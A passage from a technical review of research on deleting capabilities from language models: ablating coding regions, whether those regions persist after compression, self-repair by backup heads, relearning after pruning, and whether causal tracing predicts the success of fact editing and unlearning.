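Zeroing 24 million weights might harm any skill, especially if the weights are large, and the score tends to be higher for large weights because it multiplies by the weight's value. Kum and colleagues therefore built a matched control for each region, with the same number of weights from each of the model's weight matrices and the same spread of sizes, but no weights from the region itself. If removing the region destroys coding and removing the control doesn't, neither the number nor the size of the weights can be the reason.

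The table gives the results for regions drawn from the top 0.5%. Each cell shows the score before removal, after removing the region, and, in brackets, after removing the control instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.8 → 0.0 (59.8) | 81.5 → 18.0 (74.5) | 78.6 → 68.4 (77.8) | 8.3 → 15.3 (9.4) |
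| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 0.0 (32.3) | 54.0 → 32.0 (39.0) | 82.4 → 80.8 (80.4) | 6.3 → 7.8 (6.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.8 → 0.0 (47.0) | 68.5 → 55.5 (63.5) | 69.2 → 67.4 (66.6) | 13.3 → 21.5 (14.9) |

Coding scores fall to zero in all three models, while the control lowers them by at most about six points, so it clearly matters for coding which weights are removed. HumanEval gives no credit for a program that almost works, so a model that scores zero may still have some programming ability. Even so, the effect is much larger than any from deleting heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

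How specific the region is to coding depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing it cuts the mathematics score by more than three-quarters, leaving the model hardly able to do school mathematics. It also lowers HellaSwag by ten points and nearly doubles perplexity. Mistral loses 22 points in mathematics, but the control alone lowers the score by 15, so only about seven points are due to the choice of weights. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference from the control is eight points. In both of these models, HellaSwag is slightly higher than with the control. Kum and colleagues describe the region as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", which is fair for Mistral and the 3B model but rather generous for the 8B model.

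Removing a smaller region generally does less harm. With the top 0.25% removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still solves 3.7% of the HumanEval exercises (six out of 164) and scores 47.5 on GSM8K. However, removing only the top 0.1% does more damage to mathematics, lowering GSM8K to 40.5. This may be noise, since every figure comes from a single run. It could also be a real effect of subtracting the list of weights for general text. That list also gets longer as k grows, so a weight in the smaller region can drop out of the larger one.

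The matched control is better than the random heads and neurons used in many earlier experiments, but a region that does more damage than its control could still be important for many things besides coding, because most weights, even most of the large ones, matter little to any particular skill. Li and Subramani made a harder comparison by removing the units for one task and testing another. The equivalent here would be to locate a region for, say, chemistry by the same rule and check that removing it leaves coding ability intact. Without that test, the evidence for specificity is the GSM8K and HellaSwag scores, which are not encouraging for the 8B model.

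### The old region in a changed model

Companies rarely run a model exactly as its developer trained it. They often compress it to save memory and computing, or adapt it to a particular job. Kum and colleagues tested seven such changes to see whether a region located before a change is still the right one to remove afterwards.

Three of the seven methods were forms of quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, here in four bits, enough for only 16 different values. The simplest, RTN, rounds each weight to the nearest available value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the damage. Another three were forms of pruning, which sets some weights to zero, here 30% of them. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT also use information about how the model behaves on sample text. The last was LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by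 training a small set of additional weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The experimenters then merged the additional weights into the originals.

With three models, this gave 21 pairs of a reference model and a changed model. For quantisation and pruning, the experimenters located the region in the original model, compressed the model, and then zeroed that region in the compressed version. For LoRA, the reference was a model fine-tuned on 500 general instructions with all its weights trainable. The LoRA model was trained on the same 500 examples, but it started from the original model rather than from the reference.

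Kum and colleagues use the term "functional persistence" for whether removing the old region still destroys coding in the changed model. In almost every case, it did. Removing the region cut HumanEval scores to zero or close to it after all six kinds of compression. With LoRA, removal cut scores to zero in both Llama models and to less than a tenth of the earlier value in Mistral. Removing a matched control instead left models with between 61% and 115% of their coding scores.

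Pruning had removed little of the region beforehand, since at most 3.4% of its weights were zero. This makes the result less surprising. The small overlap was likely because magnitude pruning removes small weights and the importance score favours large ones. Fine-tuning on 500 examples, none from a coding collection, is also a mild change. Kum and colleagues tested only one strength of each kind of compression, so the old region might stop working in a model that has changed more.

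Similar evidence exists for layers, a much coarser unit. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* compares base models with versions trained further by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation. Mathematics depended on the same few layers before and after this further training, and removing them cut accuracy by as much as 80%.

### Shared, vanished and new weights

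Removing the old region still works, but would the same search find the same weights in the changed model? Kum and colleagues repeated the search there and measured the overlap:

overlap = number of weights in both the old and new regions / number in the old region.

The median overlap across the 21 pairs was about 60%. Overlap ranged from 41% to 72% after quantisation, 22% to 72% after pruning, and 41% to 73% with LoRA. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different sample texts gave an overlap of at least 92.7%, so most of the difference comes from the change to the model.

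Even the lowest overlap is far above the roughly 0.3% of weights that two random sets of this size would share. A weight can also leave the region by falling just below the cut-off, even if its role has barely changed, so the overlap figures probably exaggerate how far coding moved.

To find out which weights coding depended on after the change, the experimenters sorted the weights in the two regions into three groups and removed each group separately. Shared weights are in both regions, vanished weights only in the old one, and new weights only in the new one. The table shows HumanEval scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

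| Change to the model | Overlap | Before removal | Shared removed | Vanished removed | New removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 53% | 62.2 | 0.6 | 37.8 | 35.4 |
| AWQ | 71% | 57.9 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| GPTQ | 62% | 57.9 | 1.2 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 22% | 53.0 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Wanda | 69% | 63.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 45.1 |
| SparseGPT | 62% | 57.9 | 0.0 | 45.1 | 44.5 |
| LoRA | 73% | 56.1 | 7.3 | 50.0 | 56.1 |

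In 20 of the 21 pairs, removing the shared weights did the most damage. The number of weights alone doesn't explain this. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after GPTQ, the shared group was the smallest, with 4.2 million weights, yet removing it lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6. Removing the 6.1 million vanished weights lowered it to 18.9. The old region probably keeps working because it still contains the shared weights.

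The exception is the 8B model after magnitude pruning, where removing the new weights did the most damage. Removing the new weights also did damage in some other pairs. After RTN, it lowered the 8B model's score by 27 points, although none of these weights were in the old region. The partition experiments had no matched controls, but removing a control set about twice as large from the original model lowered the score by only three points, so the number of weights removed probably doesn't fully explain the 27-point drop.

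Deleting the old region drops the model's HumanEval score to zero but leaves millions of other weights that contribute to coding. These weights can't support coding without the shared core, at least not immediately, but they are a possible starting point for recovering the ability.

### Units that stay in place but act differently

A unit can also survive compression intact but have a different effect afterward. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2, in which earlier researchers had traced a circuit of 26 attention heads. When a sentence describes two named people going somewhere and one then handing something to the other, the circuit supplies the recipient's name. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 heads in place, but the heads that normally copy the right name to the output now mostly attended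 to the wrong name. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two names.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka say this happened because pruning removed the largest neurons, which held information the heads relied on. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their procedure, which removed the neurons with the smallest weights. The compression was also severe enough to raise perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6, and nobody would deploy such a model. Still, their result is a reason to repeat the ablation on the compressed model, as Kum and colleagues did, rather than assume that a region still works because its weights remain.

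Milder compression also changes a model's internal activity. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tracked several thousand "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, in a model with two billion weights. At seven bits per weight, the model's perplexity improved, but 19% of the features no longer closely matched their original behaviour. At four bits, the precision that Kum and colleagues used, only 12% still matched closely, but perplexity also rose by 46%, much more than in the quantised 8B model. Duan did not test whether removing features still had the same effects. The two studies are compatible if a skill can still depend on many of the same weights while the signals passing through them become less exact.

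### Removal came last

In all 21 experiments, Kum and colleagues changed the model first, then removed the region and tested coding straight away. The result helps a developer, who can locate a region once and expect to find it again in a compressed or lightly adapted version. But someone who wants to misuse a model starts from the version the developer has already cut, and changes it afterwards. The experiments included no training after removal, so they don't show that a model stays unable to code. Even in the LoRA experiments, which seem closest to such a test, the fine-tuning came before the removal.

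Whether a capability is removed before or after compression can make a large difference. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models that were fine-tuned to forget certain material and then quantised to four bits. With methods that also tried to preserve the models' usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after it. Quantisation probably restored the knowledge because this kind of fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel a small move. Zeroed weights should be safe from this, because zero normally rounds to zero.

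If somebody fine-tunes a model after a removal like Kum and colleagues', training can start to move the deleted weights away from zero at the first step. In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for a single weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where xⱼ is the weight's input and δᵢ is the sensitivity of the model's error to the output yᵢ. Setting the weight to zero does not by itself make either factor zero.

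Pochinkov and Schoots deleted whole neurons by zeroing the weights into and out of each one. A neuron with no input and no output gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't restore it, but the surviving neurons may still learn to perform its function. Pochinkov and Schoots thought the amount of retraining needed to recover a skill would be a very interesting measure of how "fundamentally" pruning had removed it, but they did not measure it because retraining large models takes a lot of compute.

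## How a network makes up for missing units

A skill can return after a deletion through retraining, but a network can also make up for missing units without any training. Later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input, so removing a unit changes what the later layers compute. Sometimes their new outputs offset part of the loss. The remaining weights don't change, and the effect appears on the first prompt the model processes after the deletion.

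When a developer tests a model after deleting units, the score already includes any immediate compensation by the remaining units. A score of zero on HumanEval, for example, means they failed to compensate. Compensation can mislead researchers earlier, when they use ablation to decide which units matter, because it can make an important unit look unimportant. Relearning affects the score only after somebody trains the model again.

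### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-weight language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token the model rated most likely to come next. A logit is a token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities.

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. An experimenter can measure it by putting that layer's output alone through the model's last step, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream and the last step turns that stream into logits. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the later layers recompute their outputs. McGrath and colleagues used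 resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation also removes information that later layers use. When the experimenters ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

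A second response came from late MLP blocks. In the intact model, these blocks often lowered the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less once an attention layer that supported the answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the restoration came from this change in the MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the measurement for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

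self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Ablating many of the later-layer heads in several model families led to some self-repair. It was generally partial, but for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the contribution that was lost.

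Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from rescaling. Before producing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. In that case, no other component has taken over the head's function. With zero ablation, rescaling alone sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the deleted head had been increasing it.

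### Backup heads

The best-documented case of real substitution is the GPT-2 circuit that supplies the name of the person who receives something. Three attention heads normally copy that name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

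To check that the backup heads caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again but held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately and adding the two results, which is similar to what happened in the toy model with two copies of the same knowledge.

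Scores computed on an intact model are poor at finding such heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless head on its activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate u twice:

growth(u) = effect of ablating u after removing the main heads − effect of ablating u in the intact model.

This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. It works only if the experimenter first removes the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of circuit, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair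 was 0.12, although eleven of the twelve correlations were positive.

A developer who wants to delete a skill should therefore search again for the units that support it after each round of deletions, as Pochinkov and Schoots did with coding neurons. A single ranking from the intact model can miss all the units that take over only after others are removed.

### The dose account

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that in much of what looks like self-repair, the component that seems to compensate was already opposing the ablated unit in the intact model. Once the unit is gone, they argue, the component has less to oppose and so subtracts less, rather than taking over the unit's work. They call such a component a counterweight.

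An invented example shows why the usual measurements can't separate a counterweight from a backup. The numbers are contributions to the right answer's logit.

| Invented model | Main unit | Second component | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Backup, main unit ablated | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Counterweight, intact | 10 | −4 | 5 | 11 |
| Counterweight, main unit ablated | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

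In both models the main unit's direct effect is 10 and ablating it lowers the total by 6, so the apparent repair is 4. But deleting the second component as well lowers the first model's total to 1 and leaves the second model's at 5. A developer who has found the main unit has therefore missed something in the first model but not in the second.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account by having four models with seven to nine billion weights judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron the value it had on the partner statement removed 53% of the model's preference for the correct answer. In each of the other three models, doing this to a pair of neurons had about the same effect.

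The experimenters then set these central neurons to a series of values and measured what later components contributed. They describe each value by a dose λ, which is +1 at the neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 at its value for the partner, and 0 halfway between. If a later component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. For most components it followed a straight line instead:

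E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the central neuron, and γ is the slope. A negative slope marks a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion can't be generalised, since Ahmad and colleagues had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The lines did predict results at two doses left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

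Ordinary ablation also gives a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Overwriting a neuron with the value v gives

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Then m is 5, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement. On the false statement Δ is +2 and the dose is +5. In both cases the neuron carries a much stronger signal for "false" than either statement normally produces, when the experimenter meant to remove the signal. A counterweight would then push towards "true", which would look like a rescue on true statements and like extra damage on false ones.

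This is a measurable version of what Li and Janson call spoofing, and it may explain some of the erratic repair that Rushing and Nanda saw. Mean ablation does better on average, but it can also overshoot when a neuron's values on the two statements are close together, and its largest dose was 5.1. Of the two main heads that Ahmad and colleagues studied in the GPT-2 name circuit, mean ablation put one outside its normal range on 40% of the prompt pairs and the other on 8%.

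If backup units make up for an ablated unit, ablation understates that unit's importance and misses the backups, so the list of units to delete is too short. If the recovery comes from counterweights, components that oppose the unit's effect, the list may be right, but the size of each performance drop depends partly on those components and on the arbitrary amount by which ablation changes the unit's output. Ranking units by those drops is then unreliable, especially with zero ablation.

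The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. In the GPT-2 circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten later heads. Seven fitted the straight line, all with negative slopes, and five of those were documented backups. Gong and colleagues' results partly agree, because the backups' contribution grew steadily as more of the main heads were removed. But most of the opposition came from one head, whose slope was seven times the next largest. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some component could have almost no effect in an intact model and become active only after an ablation.

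Without its three main heads, GPT-2 still favors the right name by 89% of its original margin. Deleting those heads would therefore not remove the skill, however one explains the role of the heads that preserve it.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different sources of repair in one experiment, using the same name task. Their accounting is

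H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads used to make, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the relief from heads that suppress the leading answer, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of rescaling. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from B, 0.32 from R and the rest from N. B doesn't measure true substitution, because it would also include any counterweights outside the suppressing heads, and because helpful and harmful changes partly cancel in the sum.

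They then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The smallest, with 410 million weights, made up the whole loss and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, made up only about a quarter, leaving its output 0.38 logits lower. A large part of the difference arose because the smallest model had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally cancelled about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model.

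On this task, then, ablation measures a unit's contribution more accurately in a larger model. Larger models still have backups, though. In the 12-billion-weight model, stopping the selected backup heads from responding increased the loss by about 0.30 logits. There were 34 of these heads, whereas a single head accounted for the same share of the positive response in the one-billion-weight model. A developer might find the main heads more easily in the larger model but have many more backup heads to find.

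Compression gave a similar pattern. When Gupta and colleagues stored the relevant heads' weights in four bits, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. All these results come from one simple task with templated sentences, and nobody has shown that knowledge of virology follows the same trend.

### Many units, one direction

Backup units take over when other units fail. A network can also spread one signal across many units, all active at once, so no single unit matters much.

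*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) found this in an unusual model with 125 million weights. A quarter of each MLP block consists of units that compute either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"), where A and B lie between 0 and 1. This makes a few of the units readable. One distinguishes common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

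Ablating that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit in which Oskin measures prediction error. Oskin then removed the direction associated with the same distinction. A direction is a particular pattern across the numbers in a token's vector, and many units can each add a little of it. If y is the layer's output and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited output is

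y′ = y − (y · d)d,

which deletes that pattern no matter which units produced it. This cost 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a second feature, which marks sentence boundaries, the figure was 228 times.

A tiny effect from ablating one unit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in that unit. The redundancy also extended across layers. Removing the logical units from all twelve layers at once raised the error by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them from each layer separately added up to about 3.5. But removing the same number of ordinary units raised the error by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint effect was not specific to the logical units.

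A developer could permanently remove a direction by changing the layer's output weights, without deleting any unit, but it's unclear whether this would remove only the hazardous capability. The difference between function words and content words matters to nearly every sentence, and a random direction is a weak control because most directions carry little information. Oskin's experiment shows how deleting single units can fail, but not that a hazardous subject has its own direction.

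### A capability as a small change to many weights

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, avoid choosing units at all. They add a small trained change to the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The matrices B and A are narrow, so their product can change W in only r independent directions. The size of the change is set by α. Fu and colleagues mostly used r = 2. They trained B and A to make the model give equal probability to a right answer and a wrong one, with penalties for large changes and for affecting how the model handles ordinary text.

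*SCALPEL* compares its method with eight others, which locate important components and then add noise to them. Each method could alter only ten components. In Llama 3.2 1B, *SCALPEL* lowered accuracy by 20 points on translation, 21 on common sense and 43 on the name task. Perplexity stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, compared with 11.1 for the original model, and the average score on 24 other tasks was between 0.47 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 originally. On the name task, the eight other methods lowered accuracy by 18 to 38 points but raised perplexity to between 20 and 210.

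This is good evidence that a trained change can be more selective than damaging whole components. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because with only 20 to 40 test questions per task, each question is worth at least 2.5 points. Common-sense scores fell by 10 to 38 points across six models from different developers, so some of the models kept much of the skill.

Fu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that capabilities occupy a small number of dimensions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they chose a small r in advance, and a small change can break something much larger, as a single universal head did in Bair and colleagues' study. Raising r to 4 or 8 generally removed less of the target skill, which could reflect how well the training worked. Fu and colleagues also say that the two dimensions need not be the unique or minimal representation of a capability.

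The method also has a weakness against anyone who can change the weights. Subtracting the same BA restores the original model exactly, so a change of equal size is always enough to undo the edit. An attacker would still have to find that change, or another that works, by fine-tuning, and the main experiments did not test how easy that is.

### Concepts that return during training

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) retrained three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, after deleting neurons. They first fine-tuned each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero, whereas Han and colleagues cut only 0.1% of neurons. Finally, they trained the damaged models on the labelling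 task again.

The table shows F1, which combines how many names a model finds with how often its labels are right and has a perfect score of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
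| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered 98% of its lost performance within two epochs, or about 400,000 words of text. Roland and colleagues' hostile test used a similar amount, half a million tokens.

However, the speed of recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so two epochs of retraining is not obviously fast by comparison. Lo and colleagues also didn't test a pruned model that had never learned the task or intact models given the same extra training, and both controls are needed to tell suppression from removal. The intact models matter here because DistilGPT2 ended up better than it started, which suggests that it had not finished learning before the pruning.

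The DistilGPT2 results also show a problem with the location measure. Removing the supposed place-name neurons hardly lowered the score, while removing the same number of random neurons halved it. A neuron can respond strongly to place names without the model depending on it to label them.

Lo and colleagues then ranked the surviving neurons again to see where the concept had reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer originally held 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. In DistilGPT2, the concept similarly moved to the second-to-last layer, and in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across the layers. These shares show where the concept was strongest, but they don't measure how much of it had returned, because the ranking compares neurons only with others in the same model.

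Neurons that took on the concept had often responded to something related before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining it also responded to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Venezuelan". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, but caution that the relationship is loose. If it holds more widely, a model relearning a dangerous subject after the neurons specific to it were deleted would probably use neurons for related, harmless subjects.

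A search found no replication of Lo and colleagues' finding in larger generative models from 2025 or 2026, although later work has tested whether models relearn hazardous knowledge after other kinds of unlearning. The closest match is *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which reports that a corrupted model's original attention heads and an MLP block resumed their old roles after three epochs of retraining on clean data. In Lo and colleagues' models, the concept moved to other neurons instead. A skill can evidently return either way, so checking that the original units are still inactive would not show that the skill is still gone.

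## Whether the measured location of a fact predicts successful editing

A single fact is easier to study than a skill such as coding. It has a subject and a right answer, so researchers can measure where a model seems to store it, change the weights there, and check whether the answer changes. They can then compare the result with the same kind of change made elsewhere. A developer who plans to delete a capability by location would hope that edits at the measured location work much better than edits elsewhere.

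### Tracing one fact

The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The experimenter runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a good model completes with "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the experimenter records every layer's output. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens in "The Space Needle" to obscure which landmark the prompt names. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter replaces one layer's output at one token with its value from the first run and lets the later layers recompute. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored value carried information about the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where that information appears.

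Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for this prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with the noise. They express each restoration as a share of that gap:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p normal − p noised).

If restoring a layer raised the probability to 0.47, its tracing effect would be about 0.51. Restoring a single layer usually has little effect, so experimenters tend to restore five or ten neighbouring layers together.

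A large tracing effect doesn't prove that a layer's own weights store the fact, because the restored value includes what earlier layers contributed, as in the made-up "Nobel Peace" circuit.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the whole internal state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name. They also conjectured that any of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

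The traced layer can change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They tried only a few prompts, but a developer who chose the peak layer would have chosen a different one for each of these wordings.

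### Editing a fact at the traced layer and elsewhere

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP block. ROME treats that matrix as a lookup table. When the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", the first half of the block produces a vector k, the key, and the matrix turns it into a vector Wk, the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

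W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and including C keeps the change to other keys small.

Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME edits work better at layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then tried to write in a false answer at each one. They mainly scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest rise possible.

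Tracing located many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that editing methods normally change, but edits at layer 6 still scored 99% on average. Across facts, the tracing effect at layer 6 had a correlation of −0.13 with edit success there, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

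They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success the choice of layer explained alone, and how much the layer and the tracing effect explained together. The figures below are for ROME.

| Experiment | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| New answer, original prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer, reworded prompt | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| New answer, facts with concentrated traces | 92.7% | 92.9% |
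| Fact erased, original prompt | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact erased, reworded prompt | 53.7% | 53.9% |

The first row is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME averaged more than 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The second row avoids this problem because the choice of layer leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained, yet tracing accounts for only another 2.4 points.

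If a fact is spread over many layers, any edit will hit part of it, so its measured location could hardly matter. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers (third row), and tracing still predicted almost nothing about editing success.

The two erasure rows are the closest to what a developer would want from a deletion, because the edit lowered the probability of the right answer without supplying a new one. The location of a fact mattered no more for erasing it than for writing over it.

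The result held when Hase and colleagues tried GPT-2 XL, a second collection of facts, three other editing procedures, and wider tracing windows. They also replaced tracing with a form of zero ablation, silencing five neighbouring MLP blocks at the subject's tokens and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. This did not predict editing success either. Across all their editing tasks, tracing added at most 3.2 points. The maximum came from an artificial task that closely copied the tracing procedure, in which they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject.

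Tracing is a better guide to where facts in general are easiest to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two ordinary language models with two that generate text by filling in masked words. In all four, tracing pointed to MLP blocks in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, and edits there worked well. But the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying edits directly.

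### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

The model's answer depends on the sum of all its layers' contributions. Suppose layers 16–20 together add 5 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 can still change the answer to "Paris" without modifying those layers, if it adds more than 5 to the logit for "Paris" or changes how the later layers process the subject. ROME's search makes such an edit easy to find because it scores each candidate value by the model's final answer, after all the later layers have run.

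Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates over five or ten others. They sum up the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging a model's layers badly damages the model, and they leave the explanation open.

Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born and converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer. In the original model, the first word related to South Africa to appear among the ten most likely was "Cape", at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The edited model seems to produce the new answer differently from how it produces facts it learned in training. This is only one example in an old model,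 but it is what we would expect if the edit overrides the original fact instead of replacing it.

The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the model to say "Germany", but it matters more to a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, because the old fact may remain in the weights even after a successful edit.

### Unlearning outside the region that learned the facts

Causal tracing might be a poor way to locate facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this possibility in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by creating a model in which they knew where the facts were located.

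The experimenters first tested three existing location methods on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which the models were meant to forget. Each method picked 10% of a model's value vectors, and the experimenters trained only those vectors to forget. A value vector is the set of weights through which one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. In both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, training a random 10% gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. In follow-up tests, one of the methods sometimes did very slightly better than random selection on one measure, but it always did worse on the other.

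For the controlled experiment, the experimenters first fine-tuned a model on the retain data only. They then trained a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget data, with everything else frozen, so whatever the model learned about the authors in that data had to come from changes to those vectors. Like the details Boglioni and colleagues planted, this avoids grading one location method against another. Finally, they made the model unlearn the forget data by training either the same 10% of value vectors or a different random 10%.

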